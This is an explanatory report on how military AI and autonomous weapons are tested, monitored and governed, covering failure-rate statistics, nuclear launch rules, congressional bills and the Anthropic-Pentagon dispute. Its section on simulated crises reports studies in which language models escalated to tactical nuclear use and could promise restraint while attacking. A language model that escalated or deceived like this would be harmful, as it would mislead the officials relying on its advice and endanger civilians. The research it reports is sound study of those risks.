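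Suppose engineers show a drone's software *n* vehicles that are not targets, and it attacks none of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
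|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 1 in 1 million |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. If the system fails once, they need about 4,750 trials in total.

Such a test will also reject many weapons that meet the standard. A drone that fails once in 2,000 trials on average fails half as often as the standard allows, but has only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Manufacturers will therefore press for a lower standard or fewer trials.

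Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough. At that rate, a drone that meets 60 civilian vehicles on each mission would wrongly attack one about every 17 missions. The Patriot units in Iraq could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so for a weapon like that the relevant rate is closer to 1 in a million. No armed force could run the three million live trials needed to demonstrate a rate that low.

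The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If 100 test flights each pass 30 vehicles, engineers may count 3,000 trials. But if the sensor's performance depends entirely on the weather that day, all 30 results on a flight will be the same. The engineers then have only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Simulation can supply millions of test cases cheaply, and the directive calls for modelling and simulation whenever feasible when testing software changes. Simulation works well for checking flight routes or whether a drone turns back at a boundary. It is less convincing for rare recognition errors, because programmers have to anticipate a strange object before they can simulate it. Engineers can test the simulator by using it to predict the results of live trials before they run them.

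The 3/*n* rule holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones. The directive requires testing against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A service could give a separate team several weeks to deceive the weapon, then count how many of the team's methods work. This might reveal a fault that 3,000 ordinary trials had missed, though it would not produce a failure rate.

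### Software updates and new theatres

A test result applies only to the software version that engineers tested. If they retrain the model to recognise a new vehicle, it may start to misidentify an old one, so 3,000 failure-free trials of the previous version no longer support the same bound on the failure rate. At 20 flights a day, repeating the trials would take 150 days, so a drone with monthly updates would always be several versions ahead of its test results.

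Under the directive, services must collect data after initial operational testing and test later changes to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's operational test office directs this work. Each new "operating state" (what the system is doing, such as searching or tracking) needs further tests. If an update let a drone move from searching straight to attacking, the service might have to test the whole weapon again.

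This method suits conventional software better than neural networks. Retraining can change which vehicles a drone recognises without adding an operating state, so the more specific rules might not apply. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but under the directive the service decides with the test office how much testing is "appropriate". Officials must also check that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly. This is sensible because dangerous faults need quick correction, but each correction creates another version to test.

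Engineers can reduce the work of retesting by recording sensor data from earlier trials and running each new version on it overnight. They would also need some scenes the developers had never seen, or the developers might gradually fit the software to the test. If the limits on area and number of attacks were in a separate component, updates to the targeting model would leave it unchanged, and engineers could keep much of the earlier evidence that it works.

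Test results can provide less assurance in a new theatre, even if the software stays the same. Suppose 2,850 of the 3,000 trials took place in open country and 150 in towns, all without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent overall, but 3/150, or 2 percent, for towns alone. If the drone then fights only in towns, the 2 percent bound applies. At a 2 percent failure rate, a drone that encounters 60 civilian vehicles on a mission would make an average of 1.2 wrongful attacks, compared with 0.06 at 0.1 percent.

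A service should report results separately for each kind of environment, target and weather, and approve the weapon only for conditions where it has enough evidence. It is easier to decide which changes in surroundings are substantial enough to require a new senior review in peacetime than after a commander has asked for the weapon.

### Whether projects follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines

The Pentagon has separate guidelines for building AI responsibly. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how closely projects follow them. The department had 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026.

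*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (NPR, 2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. But four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

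The six teams that identified risks may be the more careful ones, since a team that doesn't look for risks won't report any. Ten projects are also too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because projects that plan monitoring early can build in the sensors and records it needs. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

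The office that helps projects apply the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the forum that handles these issues clearer responsibilities and regular meetings. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October.

The operational test office has also shrunk since May 2025, when Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Testing continued because the services carry out most of the tests, but the office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the plans for major programmes and judges the results independently of the service that wants the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, it also decides what data services collect after fielding and which changes need more tests.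 As autonomous weapons become more common and their software changes more often, a smaller staff will have more of these decisions to make.

### Monitoring after fielding and registers of incidents

Before approving a weapon for fielding, officials must verify that a system is in place to detect changes in the weapon's environment, data and use that could cause failures. The directive does not specify what to measure. A military service could track how often operators stop an attack, how often the sensor detects objects it can't classify, and how much of the fighting takes place in conditions that the tests covered.

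The approval could also set a threshold for suspending the weapon. Suppose tests suggest at most one wrongful attack per 1,000 encounters with civilian vehicles, but troops report three in the first 500. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more would be about 1.4 percent. The service should then stop using the weapon until engineers know why.

Mistakes in combat are hard to discover. Engineers can inspect every vehicle after a test, but after a battle, particularly behind enemy lines, nobody may learn whether a burned truck carried soldiers or a family. A series of strikes with no reported errors is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of error-free trials. Video from the weapon, satellite images and reports from residents can provide some of the missing information.

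Units can learn from one another's mistakes if the armed forces keep a common register of AI incidents. The House subcommittee's proposals would establish a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The programme would cover development, testing, purchasing and operations, so it could catch a fault long before a weapon reached troops. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence act would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing.

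A useful register entry would identify the software version, the conditions and the limits in force. The register also needs to record how often troops use each weapon, because five wrongful attacks in 500 encounters would be alarming, while five in five million might be better than human soldiers could manage. It should include near misses too, since a drone that locks on to an ambulance and turns away only because an operator intervenes shows the same fault as one that hits it.

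People may hide mistakes if reporting them could end their careers. Civil aviation offers a partial model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, who get limited protection from penalties for unintentional violations. An army could collect reports of honest errors on similar terms while still investigating possible crimes. Enemies would want to read the reports, so much of their content would have to stay secret, but legislators and test officials could have access.

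Someone also has to act on the register's entries. Specialists already had a patch for the timing error at Dhahran, so a register would have helped the soldiers there only if it had also set someone a deadline for installing the patch.

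## Nuclear weapons and other decisions reserved for national leaders

Testing can't show how a machine would handle the start of a nuclear war, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought one. A state could reserve certain decisions for national leaders and forbid AI to make them, however well it does in tests.

Launching nuclear weapons is the usual example of a decision reserved for national leaders. Others are starting a war, widening one to a new country or a new kind of target, and giving weapons standing permission to attack during a crisis. These decisions are hard to reverse, and they depend on political judgments that can't be made from sensor data, such as whether an island is worth fighting for. They are also rare, so reserving them for leaders puts little burden on an armed force.

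Nuclear launch is the easiest decision to reserve for national leaders, because only a few people can order it and they follow a fixed procedure. The start of a war is much harder to define. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat fires on a foreign navy's drone in disputed waters, the foreign navy sinks the boat, and nearby ships return fire. Two countries could be at war within an hour without any leader having chosen it, and a rule that "AI may not start a war" would not have helped the boat's operators decide what to do.

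A list of actions that need a leader's order would be more practical. It might include the first use of force against another state's troops, any attack across a border, and any strike on a nuclear power's missiles, warning satellites or command posts. An enemy that loses its warning satellites may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming, even if the attacker only wanted to blind the enemy's conventional forces.

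Standing permission to fire is a decision that leaders make in advance. During a naval standoff, for example, a president might allow ships' guns to fire automatically at any drone that comes within 5 km. This may be sensible self-defence, but it also lets a foreign drone pilot determine when the shooting starts. Leaders could reduce the danger by naming the permitted targets and making the permission lapse after 24 hours unless they renew it.

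### From warning to launch

The table follows the American procedure for responding to a missile attack.

| Step | Who acts | How AI could shape the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missiles | Warning crews | Classify a flash as a missile or as sunlight |
| Officers assess whether the attack is real | Senior warning officers | Estimate the probability of an attack |
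| Advisers brief the president | The president and advisers | Summarise the evidence and predict the enemy's next move |
| The president chooses a response | The president | Draw up the options, choose their targets and estimate the deaths |
| The president confirms his identity with a code, and a command centre sends the order | Command-centre officers | Check and route the message |
| Crews verify the order and launch | Missile and submarine crews | Schedule and guide the missiles |

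A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take half as long. The president might have ten minutes or less to decide, because some of that time is needed to detect and assess the attack and to send the order.

Software could influence nearly every step of a nuclear decision even if the president formally made the choice. If a screen gives a 97 percent probability of attack and lists three responses, all nuclear, a president who wants to wait has to overrule the software and think of a fourth option. The officers who approved the school in Minab as a target had far more time than a president would have, and they still relied on a bad record.

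People have caught false alarms by looking beyond the warning display. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles than the few on his screen.

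Petrov's reasoning reflects a general problem with rare events. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a second, fully independent system of the same quality also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to about 99 percent. If the second system shared the first one's data and made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at about 1 percent.

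These figures are invented, but they also show why leaders can't rely on sensors alone to assess whether an attack is real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 1,000, the first alarm alone would mean a 91 percent chance that the attack was real. The same alarm can therefore justify opposite conclusions, depending on what leaders believe about the enemy's intentions.

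A complete ban on AI in warning systems would probably be a mistake. These systems already depend on automatic processing, and better software might recognise a training scenario or a reflection sooner, which would give the president more time. A safer rule would allow AI but require a second source that the same software had not processed. It would also give officers access to the raw data.

AI used for targeting could also make nuclear war more likely without taking any part in a decision to launch. If it becomes good at finding mobile missile launchers, the country that owns them may fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to launch early.

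### Bans on launching, targeting and warning

The main American commitment began as policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and planning. But a president can replace such a policy at any time. A White House framework of October 2024 repeated the commitment as a ban, and NSPM-11 has since rescinded the memorandum that the framework accompanied.

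Congress put a weaker version into law in the defence act for fiscal 2025. The act made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This statement of policy carries no penalty and does not specify which uses of AI would violate it.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets.

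Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon, or for "the execution of launching or detonating" one. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* has the same ban on launching or detonating but does not mention nuclear targeting. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), argues that the launch decision should remain solely with the commander in chief.

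| Measure | Status | Launch | Choice of nuclear targets | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Policy | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act | Law, as a statement of policy | Requires human actions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Senate committee's clause | Draft, June 2026 | Bans AI and autonomy from the decision | No ban | No ban |
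| Slotkin's bill | Introduced | Bans AI from the execution | No specific ban | No ban |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced | Bans AI from the execution | Bans AI | No ban |

The difference between "decision" and "execution" could matter, because the committee's clause would apparently let AI carry out a launch after the president had ordered it. The two senators' bills would prevent that, but a strict reading might also ban AI in a missile's guidance or in the software that times a launch. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring a person to give the order and people to carry out each step needed to release the weapon. The committee's clause has the advantage of covering autonomy as well as AI, because a machine that launched missiles under a few fixed rules would be just as dangerous without machine learning.

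Gillibrand's ban on targeting is the most ambitious of these provisions and the hardest to apply. Nuclear planners have used computers for decades to match weapons to targets. The bill doesn't specify whether AI "selects" a target if it finds a missile launcher in a satellite image and a planner adds the launcher to a list. The word "select" is unclear in the same way in the Pentagon's rules for conventional weapons.

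Section 6 of the bill prohibits some nuclear uses of AI, but section 3 lists the same uses among the "high-consequence" ones that a senior official must approve before deployment. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, objected that an under secretary could end up approving AI for nuclear command and control. This objection seems wrong for launch and target selection, because an official's approval cannot override a statutory ban. It is stronger for early warning, which the bill doesn't prohibit. One senior official could approve an AI warning system, and section 3 wouldn't require even that approval unless the defense secretary added such systems to its list.

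The committee passed its defence bill by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand, Slotkin and Mark Kelly, who had also introduced an AI bill, voting against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The vote was on the whole bill, including more than $1 trillion in spending, so it is weak evidence of their view of the nuclear clause.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on its own draft and the bill the House passed in July. The committee did not mention the nuclear clause in its announcement. Negotiators often drop or reword provisions that began in one chamber, so the clause may not have survived, despite its approval in June. It will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

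Nobody in the Pentagon says it wants AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The best argument for Congress to ban it anyway is that a statute would outlast the officials who made that promise. A ban would also impose little burden, because it would not take away any weapon or slow down any current operation. For the same reason, a ban limited to the launch decision would do little about the steps before it, where AI is much more likely to be used.

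### Language models in simulated crises

Staff might well ask a chatbot for advice in a crisis, though nobody is known to have proposed letting one launch missiles. Several researchers have studied what a chatbot could recommend.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes one of the first large experiments. Eight copies of a language model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack.

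All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up their arms. They rarely launched nuclear attacks. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was that it had the weapons and should use them. That version was never meant for ordinary users, and all five models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

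Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested much more capable models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while attacking. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

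The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Large nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply as a stated deadline approached.

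If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 76 to nearly 100 percent. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it applies only to this game, with these models and instructions.

There are good reasons to doubt that real crises would go the same way. The models in Payne's game faced no voters, allies or frightened generals, and their decisions killed nobody. A model may recognise a war game from its training data and play to win, much as a person might invade a neighbour in a board game. A menu with many nuclear options may also suggest that using one is normal. No people played the game for comparison, so the 95 percent figure doesn't show how much more willing the models were than people would have been.

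An earlier experiment did make that comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had OpenAI models simulate the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many choices. But *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a review of this research, quotes the study's finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. This result is much milder than Payne's, though it comes from older models and a crisis that gave players less reason to consider nuclear weapons.

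The wording of the instructions can also affect the outcome. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that Payne ran every simulation in English and investigates whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing of recent models to proliferation and arms control, which is useful because a good adviser should know how to defuse a crisis as well as how to win it.

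Sensitivity to prompts weakens any claim that a model has a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons, but it should not reassure a headquarters that wants advice. If a deadline or a change of language can alter the recommendation when the facts are the same, the officer who writes the prompt influences the advice, perhaps without anyone noticing. Real crises also come with deadlines, which made GPT-5.2 more aggressive.

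Payne's three models had all received safety training, but they still used nuclear weapons readily when they played a national leader. Good behavior with ordinary users therefore does not show that a model will be cautious in a war. A headquarters that used such models could ask several of them to argue for waiting, using differently worded prompts, and treat large differences between the answers as a warning. It should not treat agreement as proof that the advice is sound, since all three models escalated.

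### What the United States and China have agreed

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. It isn't a treaty, doesn't define human control, and provides no means of verification. Like the Senate committee's clause, it covers only the decision, not warning or targeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment in 2022 that also covered actions critical to informing the decision.

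Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

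Bessent's version would cover far more than the Lima statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons. But it is a much weaker commitment, since neither government has published a text that the other could cite. The two governments could also disagree about what "involved" means. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon is in some sense involved in its attacks, so the United States could claim that its existing policy already complies. China might interpret the word more strictly or just as loosely.

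A short written agreement could settle some of this. The United States and China could confirm the Lima commitment, extend it to attacks on each other's nuclear command and warning systems, and promise to tell each other quickly when a military AI system malfunctions. Axios reported that after an earlier summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, which could carry such messages.

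Rival governments could not verify each other's compliance with a ban on AI launch decisions. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government will let a rival examine the software in its nuclear command centre, and a technician could change the software after the inspectors left. A promise may still be useful if both governments would rather not automate but fear that the other will. It gives them less reason to rush to automate, and gives officers in each country an argument against colleagues who propose it.

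Wider agreement looks distant. At the third international conference on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the final recommendations, heise online reported. The United States and China did not sign. Denise Garcia, a member of a commission that advises the conference, called for a "hard red line" against AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

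### Whether automated retaliation would strengthen deterrence

The most serious argument against keeping people in control of nuclear launch is that an attack could kill them before they respond. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy expecting retaliation. An enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought it could destroy the government and its communications in the first few minutes. A machine that was certain to retaliate would remove that temptation.

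In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a nearly automatic system for nuclear retaliation called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, a small crew in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the one they built kept a human crew.

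In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build an AI system with responses chosen in advance, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They were right that warning times may shrink, but this would also leave less time to discover that a warning is false, and automating the response would remove the last chance to do so.

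Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on the government is 1 in 10,000 each year, and a machine that retaliates automatically would halve it. The machine would then prevent an average of one attack every 20,000 years. If a false launch is as bad as a real attack, the machine must cause fewer than one false launch every 20,000 years to do more good than harm. To show this with the usual 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 60,000 years of realistic operation without a false launch.

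These numbers are guesses, and a government that thought a surprise attack was much more likely would accept a less reliable machine. Switching the machine on only during crises would reduce the opportunities for error. However, sensors are most likely to detect explosions during a crisis, and cyberattacks or damage may cut communications, so the daily risk of error would be higher than average.

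Countries can also protect their ability to retaliate without automating the decision. A submarine hidden at sea doesn't need to fire within minutes, because an attack on the capital doesn't destroy it. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack wipes out the government. The commanders can spend hours finding out what happened before they open the letter. The United States, Russia, China and France also have nuclear-armed submarines, so the case for automated retaliation is weak for them too.

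The incentive for automatic retaliation is stronger for a country with a small arsenal and leaders who fear assassination. In 2022, North Korea adopted a law under which its forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered their command system. The law may refer to orders that officers would carry out rather than to a machine. Either way, it makes attacking the leadership riskier, but it also means a false report of an attack could start a nuclear war. Other countries can reduce that danger by not threatening North Korea's command system in a crisis. Their leaders would have to make that decision before any software started choosing targets.

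## Legislatures, suppliers and the assignment of responsibility

National leaders who reserve a decision for themselves can later hand it to software. The Pentagon has similar freedom with Directive 3000.09, because it writes the rules, judges whether a weapon meets them and can change them. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive without disobeying anyone, unlike a soldier, who may face a court-martial for disobeying a lawful order. An armed force will usually keep rules that have become inconvenient only if someone outside it insists.

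American courts seldom rule on whether a military attack was justified. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 federal appeals judges refused to decide whether the attack had been justified, because they considered that a question for the elected branches.

Legislatures' power over the armed forces varies by country. The German government needs parliament's approval for armed missions abroad. Parliament can reject or end a mission, but it can't amend the government's terms. A British government can legally go to war without a vote in Parliament. The US Congress has the constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, and it controls their funding.

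### What a statute adds to a directive

The Pentagon can replace a directive without asking anyone outside the executive branch, but a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress can also enforce a statute by withholding money. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would let the Air Force secretary's office spend only 85 percent of its travel funds until it submits a missile strategy that the previous year's act required. Congress could demand a report on autonomous weapons in the same way.

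Congress has turned military policy into law before. In 2005, after American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, it limited military interrogators to the techniques in an Army manual. President George W. Bush signed the law but added that he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. The Army could still revise the manual.

Two of the 2026 bills on military AI deal with that loophole differently. The HALO Act, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, would require weapons to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If the Pentagon later loosened those principles, weapons would still have to meet the old ones. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, ties its legal reviews to existing directives "or successor" directives. The Pentagon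 could therefore change what those reviews involve without going back to Congress.

### The Senate committee's framework

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
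- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target selection data and logic;
- comply with international law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It would also write the existing senior review into law and create a register of incidents. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not opposed to it.

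Most of this came from the Coons-Reed bill, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's version, *S. 4682* (2026), would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly added a provision to the committee's draft to keep people in charge of lethal force.

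| | Committee's draft | HALO Act | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate" judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander has ultimate discretion and control | "Appropriate" judgment and consistent monitoring |
| Stopping a weapon | Means of intervention and manual control | Procedures to end an attack and disable every function | Means to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system |
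| Senior review | The existing review, made law | Three officials, before development and before fielding | One under secretary, before prototyping and before fielding |
| Records | Target selection data and logic | The same, plus operators' actions | System data after initial testing |

The Coons-Reed bill is stricter than the directive in some ways. Its review would start before prototyping, and each approval would expire after three years, so a system would need another review even if nobody had reported a change. But the bill would leave verification to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, while the directive requires three officials to agree, including one responsible for policy rather than technology.

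The bill also has some odd drafting. It sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels are based on the risk to life if a weapon fails, which is little or none for Level 1 and moderate to high for Level 2. The section that creates the levels requires the same review for both and doesn't explain how much judgment either one needs. It is also unclear whether the review covers agents that prepare targeting options. They might count as "artificial intelligence capabilities", which the review covers along with weapons, but they also seem to fit an exemption for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

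Another exemption would allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors. The defense secretary would first have to review it and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, then notify Congress. *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, describes this as requiring a manual override until AI systems reach a threshold of reliability. The comparison is sensible because the alternatives also make mistakes. But showing that a weapon makes fewer rare errors would take thousands of trials of each weapon, and the bill doesn't set a number of trials.

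Any one of the congressional defence committees could block this exemption by objecting within 30 days. However, a president might treat a committee's objection as advice, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law.

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a House bill from July, takes a more practical approach to targeting software. For five years, it would require commanders or operators to verify each target with a source not generated solely by AI, with an exemption for missile defence. This requirement would stop them from relying solely on one AI system to confirm another's output. It would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated database entry apparently came from people.

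### What reached the negotiated bill

None of these rules is law. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June and reported it to the full Senate on 15 June. A motion to move towards debating it failed on 14 July. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. The negotiated text that the committee released on 8 December draws on the committee's draft rather than on a bill passed by the Senate, which suggests that the full Senate never voted on the framework.

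A House provision would instead tell the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision covers Maven and planning agents, which the directive mostly leaves out, but it would let the Pentagon decide what the guidelines require.

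Some proposals survived the negotiations. The contents list of the negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a test repository and regional test hubs, which a House subcommittee had proposed, and a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

The fate of the human-oversight rules is uncertain. In the Senate committee's draft, they were mainly in section 1647, which has the same heading as the core of the Coons-Reed bill, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. The committee's December announcement mentions neither section. Negotiators may have kept the rules, weakened them or replaced them with the House's guidelines. Both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it before any of it binds the Pentagon.

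### The case against fixing the rules in law

Technology changes faster than statutes. Senator Mike Rounds has said that any policy on military AI could be out of date within six months, and a law is harder to correct than a policy. A clause that makes sense for today's drones might ban a safer design in 2029. This is a good argument against writing technical details into law, but a weaker one against a duty to keep records or to be able to stop a weapon, which would probably still make sense then. Congress also passes a defence act every year, so it has regular chances to fix a mistake.

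Speed also matters to the Pentagon because a statutory review could keep a useful weapon from troops even when the secretary wanted to send it. Hegseth has complained of committee cycles that last months or years. A narrow emergency waiver would address this problem. The Coons-Reed bill includes one for updated legal reviews, but its wording is strange because it lets officials "temporarily" waive a review "for longer than one year" in response to a conflict.

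A public law also gives information to the enemy. If American drones could not choose new targets after losing contact, as the HALO Act would require, an enemy would know in advance that jamming could protect its trucks. Congress could put some limits in a classified annex, but the public couldn't check them, and an enemy that jams drones every day would probably work out the rule anyway.

Presidents can also object that Congress has no power to direct the details of a war. The line between making rules for the armed forces and commanding them is unclear, and a ban on one kind of weapon is easier to defend than a rule about when a particular battery may fire. A president who thought a rule unconstitutional might ignore it, and the courts might decline to intervene.

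Supporters of a statute reply that rules help adoption. Coons's office argues that rigorous oversight is "not a brake on adoption" but a condition for confidence in it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the 2027 act. People who want a ban on autonomous weapons have a separate reason to doubt a statute, since the Senate committee's framework would write a procedure for approving such weapons into law.

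The case for a statute seems stronger on balance, provided the statute is short. It should set the duties that the Pentagon might otherwise drop for convenience, such as independent testing, record-keeping and notice to Congress, and leave time limits and sensor standards to officials. Those duties also need funding. The committee's draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

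### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress was debating these rules, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, tried to set some by contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The dates below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and from Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

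| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a $200 million Pentagon contract |
| January 2026 | Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and sets a deadline of 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude presents a "significant supply chain risk" |
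| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal judge in San Francisco finds a parallel designation unlawful |
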